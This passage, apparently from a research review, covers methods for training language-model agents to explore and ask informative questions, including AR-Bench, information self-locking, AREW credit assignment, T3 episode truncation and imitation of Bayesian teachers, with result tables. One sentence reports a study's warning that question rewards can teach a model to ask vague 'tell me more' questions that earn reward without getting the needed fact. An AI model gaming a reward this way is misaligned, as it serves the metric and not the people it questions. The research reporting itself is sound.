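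| Explorer | Coverage (%) | Effect of its findings on task success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on task success | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task success | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 23.4% to 73.9%, while its coverage fell by about a third. After training, Qwen2.5 7B explored for an average of 7 to 12 steps, depending on the world, compared with 37 to 63 before.

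These practice tasks were interactive and hid information from the model, so training on complete questions can't be the only cause of poor exploration. Training that rewards only finishing the task can also teach a model to stop looking. This evidence is limited, though, because a model that has practised only set tasks may just have become worse at following an instruction to explore, and might still explore when a task requires it.

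To address this, Ye and colleagues mixed practice attempts without a task into training and rewarded them for coverage. Training with one such attempt for every five ordinary ones raised Qwen3-4B's average task success from 73.9% to 77.2%. Letting this model explore before each task raised its success to 79.5%, but the model trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first.

Rewarding a model for coverage improves how it looks for information and makes it less likely to stop early. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%. However, the reward gives every item the same weight, so it doesn't teach the model which facts matter for a particular task.

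### AR-Bench, then and now

Several training studies use AR-Bench, a set of 6,040 puzzles that Zhou and colleagues released in 2025. It has three kinds of game, each with 25 rounds of questions:

- In the detective cases, the model questions five suspects to find the only one who had a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon.
- In the situation puzzles, it asks yes/no questions to explain a strange event, such as a woman's friend receiving a letter from her dated a week after her funeral.
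- In number guessing, it must find a four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number.

GPT-4o found only 35% of the numbers, far fewer than undergraduates. In early attempts at training, a Llama model that learned to imitate selected questions found none of the numbers, and a method that trained on pairs of better and worse questions (DPO) left the model below its untrained score in two of the three games. The training questions came from Llama 3.1 8B, which also performed poorly at the games.

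Number guessing is now close to solved. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3-mini found 95.3% of the numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.8%. Training raised a Qwen2.5 7B model from 20.9% to 99.7%. The researchers adapted some of the puzzles, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with GPT-4o's.

The other two games have proved harder. With *BALAR*'s calculated questions, the open model QwQ-32B solved 51% of the detective cases, where random guessing would solve 20%, and 71% of the situation puzzles. The 71% comes from a new measure based on meaning. The original measure compares the letters in the model's explanation with those in the true one, so a scrambled answer could get full marks. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

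### How poor questions and poor belief tracking protect each other

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* why rewarding a model for its final answer can fail to improve its questions. An active task requires the model both to choose useful questions and to update its beliefs using the replies.

Suppose a model asks which medicines a patient takes and learns that the patient has taken isoniazid for six months. If the model ignores the reply and gives the wrong diagnosis, training discourages the whole episode, including the good question. If most of its questions instead bring the reply "I can't answer that", the model has almost no information with which to practise updating its beliefs. Poor questioning and poor updating therefore each stop the other from improving, which the researchers call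 information self-locking.

They express this as limits on how much one round of training can improve each skill while both are weak:

gain in questioning ≤ η × α × T

gain in belief tracking ≤ η × (β₁ × Q + β₂ × T)

Here Q is the current skill at questioning, T is the current skill at belief tracking, η is the training step size, and the other symbols are task-dependent constants. If Q and T are both close to zero, neither can grow quickly. The result relies on several simplifying assumptions and predicts slow progress rather than none.

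An experiment on MediQ's medical interviews supports this account. The researchers replaced every patient reply with "Unknown" and measured the effect on a Qwen2.5 7B model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Real replies (%) | Every reply "Unknown" (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised accuracy by almost 20 points with real patient replies and by 25 points without any. The whole improvement therefore came from answering better without the patient's help, and the interview added about half as much accuracy as before. This shortcut works in MediQ, where models can often guess the answer.

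Models can also track their beliefs poorly when they don't have to ask for anything. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, evidence about cyberattacks in instalments and asked after each instalment which group was responsible. The models rarely changed their first answer. In the benchmark's interactive tasks, a smaller share of their questions was relevant in later turns. The models ran with their built-in reasoning off or at its minimum, which probably made both problems worse.

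Rewarding only the final answer is sometimes enough. In number guessing, training with this reward and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised Qwen2.5 7B from 20.9% to 91.6%. The opening facts in that task give no clue to the number, and every reply is exact.

### Giving credit to single steps

To break the loop, Zou and colleagues use a method called AREW, which adds a critique to each step during training. A question gets a plus if the reply contains new information and a minus if it doesn't. A belief update gets a plus if the model's stated confidence in the correct answer rises and a minus if it falls.

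Reinforcement learning gives each step a number, its advantage, which determines how strongly to encourage or discourage that step. AREW changes it as follows:

new advantage = A + λu

A is the ordinary advantage and λ sets the strength of the critiques. In an episode with P plus steps and N minus steps, u is 1/P for each plus step and −1/N for each minus step. These values add up to zero, so AREW only moves credit between the steps of an episode.

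For example, suppose an interview has one useful question and three useless ones, and ends in a wrong diagnosis that gives each question an advantage of −0.5. With λ at 0.6, the useful question's advantage rises to 0.1 (−0.5 + 0.6), and the advantage of each useless question falls to −0.7. Training then encourages the useful question even though the diagnosis was wrong.

The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's scores on three tasks. In FloDial, the model diagnoses a user's technical problem, and in the preference task it works out someone's tastes by asking them to compare items.

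| Task | Untrained | Reward for the outcome only | With AREW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediQ | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
| FloDial, hard version | 13.3 | 21.3 | 42.3 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 10.0 | 18.3 | 80.3 |

The MediQ scores differ from those in the "Unknown" experiment, which evidently used another training run or setting.

AREW improves both questioning and belief tracking but doesn't directly teach a model when to stop. Critiquing only the questions also improved belief tracking, as the theory predicts. The method needs reasonably accurate critiques, and the belief critiques require the correct answer during training. Reversing a random 10% of the critiques lowered the preference score from 80.3 to 40.0, but reversing 20% lowered it only to 65.0, so results also seem to vary a good deal between training runs.

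Other researchers include a reward for asking in the score. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives an agent 0.3 for a question about a missing fact and subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Ignoring a further bonus at the end, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a missing fact. *When and What to Ask* (2026) discourages stopping early by subtracting 2 for an answer before the last turn, but only 1 for a wrong final answer. Forcing a model to ask questions has a similar effect, but only while someone is there to reject early answers.

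*InfoPO* (2026) describes the risk that such rewards will also teach a model to ask "Could you tell me more?", which brings long replies but not necessarily the missing fact.

### Cutting off episodes that have gone wrong

T3, the method behind the 99.7% score in number guessing, shortens the training episodes without changing the reward. Zou and colleagues developed it because a model that has lost track of a problem tends to repeat itself, and the turns that follow can distort the credit training assigns to good questions asked earlier.

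Suppose a model's estimated chance of success is 0.3 before a good question and 0.5 after it. The model then misreads a reply, makes 15 useless guesses and fails. Over the whole episode, the chance falls from 0.3 to 0, so training discourages the good question. If the episode instead ends where the model loses track, the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and training encourages the question.

Nobody can observe that moment directly, so T3 uses a different warning sign for each task. In number guessing, it ends the episode when a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In situation puzzles, it ends the episode after five uninformative replies in a row, and in a task about identifying hidden circuits, after three tests that rule nothing out.

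With PPO, T3 raised Qwen2.5 7B's circuit score from 61.7% to 77.8%. With GRPO, another standard algorithm, it raised the number-guessing score from 61.3% to 91.4%. In film recommendation, ordinary training lowered the model's score from 27.7% to between 12% and 24.3%, depending on the algorithm, whereas T3 raised it to between 32.7% and 55.7%.

Some of this benefit comes from shorter episodes. Ending each circuit episode at random, with a 10% chance at every step, raised the score to 69.0%, a gain almost half as large as T3's. Raising the chance to 50% reduced the score to 13.2%.

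T3 mainly protects what a model learns about asking good questions, and it discourages the model from repeating itself after it forms a mistaken belief. It doesn't teach the model when to answer, because the cuts happen only in training.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

The Battleship system calculated the best question during the game. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* uses such calculations in training instead. A small program updates its belief after each reply and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate the program from thousands of its games, which did not overlap with the test games.

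The student has three tasks. In the first, it tests three hidden circuits up to 18 times and must describe them completely. In the second, it asks someone to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others. In the third, it finds a secret word among 40 using feedback on each letter.

One group of student models copied only the teacher's actions. Another also wrote down the teacher's belief before acting, for example by listing the words still possible.

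| Player | Circuits fully solved (%) | Best film recommended (%) | Guesses per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3.2 | 32.0 |
| Student copying actions | 92.0 | 8.5 | 19.2 |
| Student copying actions and beliefs | 92.7 | 34.5 | 3.4 |
| Bayesian teacher | 100 | 41.0 | 2.3 |

Copying actions was enough in the circuit task because each test reveals part of the answer. In the film task, the student must infer tastes from the comparisons and then score 40 films. Giving the action-only student its teacher's questions hardly changed its recommendations, while applying an ideal calculation to the student's own questions recovered much of the teacher's success. The student had mostly learned to ask but couldn't interpret the replies, and writing down the belief largely fixed this.

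The teacher's questions also mattered. Students solved 92% of the episodes when their teacher chose circuit tests to maximize information, 50% when it chose them at random, and none when the teacher was Llama 3.1 70B. This may help explain why imitation failed in AR-Bench, where the examples also came from a language model.

*BALAR* applies the same idea to clinical interviews. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that the system had calculated for 70 patients, then had it interview 70 others. Every interview lasted 25 questions, so the training did not address when to stop. To measure the questioning alone, the researchers had a fixed Qwen2.5 32B model diagnose each patient from the transcript.

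| Training | Qwen's accuracy (%) | Llama's own accuracy (%) | Different questions asked (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 52.9 | 2.3 |
| Imitation | 72.9 | 63.5 | 5.1 |
| Imitation, then preference for informative questions | 74.8 | 62.9 | 7.4 |
| Imitation, then reward for reducing uncertainty | 75.6 | 63.9 | 6.9 |

The untrained model spent most of its 25 turns repeating itself. Qwen scores 83.6% when given all the patient's facts, so better questions closed about half of the gap, without a verifier like REFINE's. The two later stages of training improved the questions further but hardly changed Llama's own accuracy, which suggests that it was by then limited mainly by how well it used the replies.

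### Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

Training helps with new examples of the same task, such as the new patients in *BALAR*. It also helps when the task changes somewhat. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed the conditions for using them and added distractions in ALFWorld, the model with exploration training lost less of its success than the one trained only on tasks.

But T3's advantage can shrink as tasks differ more from the training examples. With 10 candidate circuits, as in training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86.3% with T3 and 67.8% without it. With 30 candidates, the scores were 35.7% and 31.5%. Zou and colleagues trained and tested AREW on the same kinds of task, so their results provide little evidence about transfer.

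*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* includes the strictest test, in which students trained on two of its three tasks and then attempted the third, in every combination. All of them solved the tasks they had trained on, but none did clearly better than the untrained model on the new task, and one did worse. The students had learned separate procedures for circuits, films and words, rather than a general habit of asking whatever would most reduce their uncertainty.

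Two kinds of task may be too few to teach a general habit, and the experiment used one small model with a single training run for each condition. Belief tracking may also transfer more easily than questioning. In 2025 work by Linlu Qiu and others, models that learned to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions for one kind of recommendation kept some of that skill on other kinds, including shopping, but they did not have to choose their own questions.
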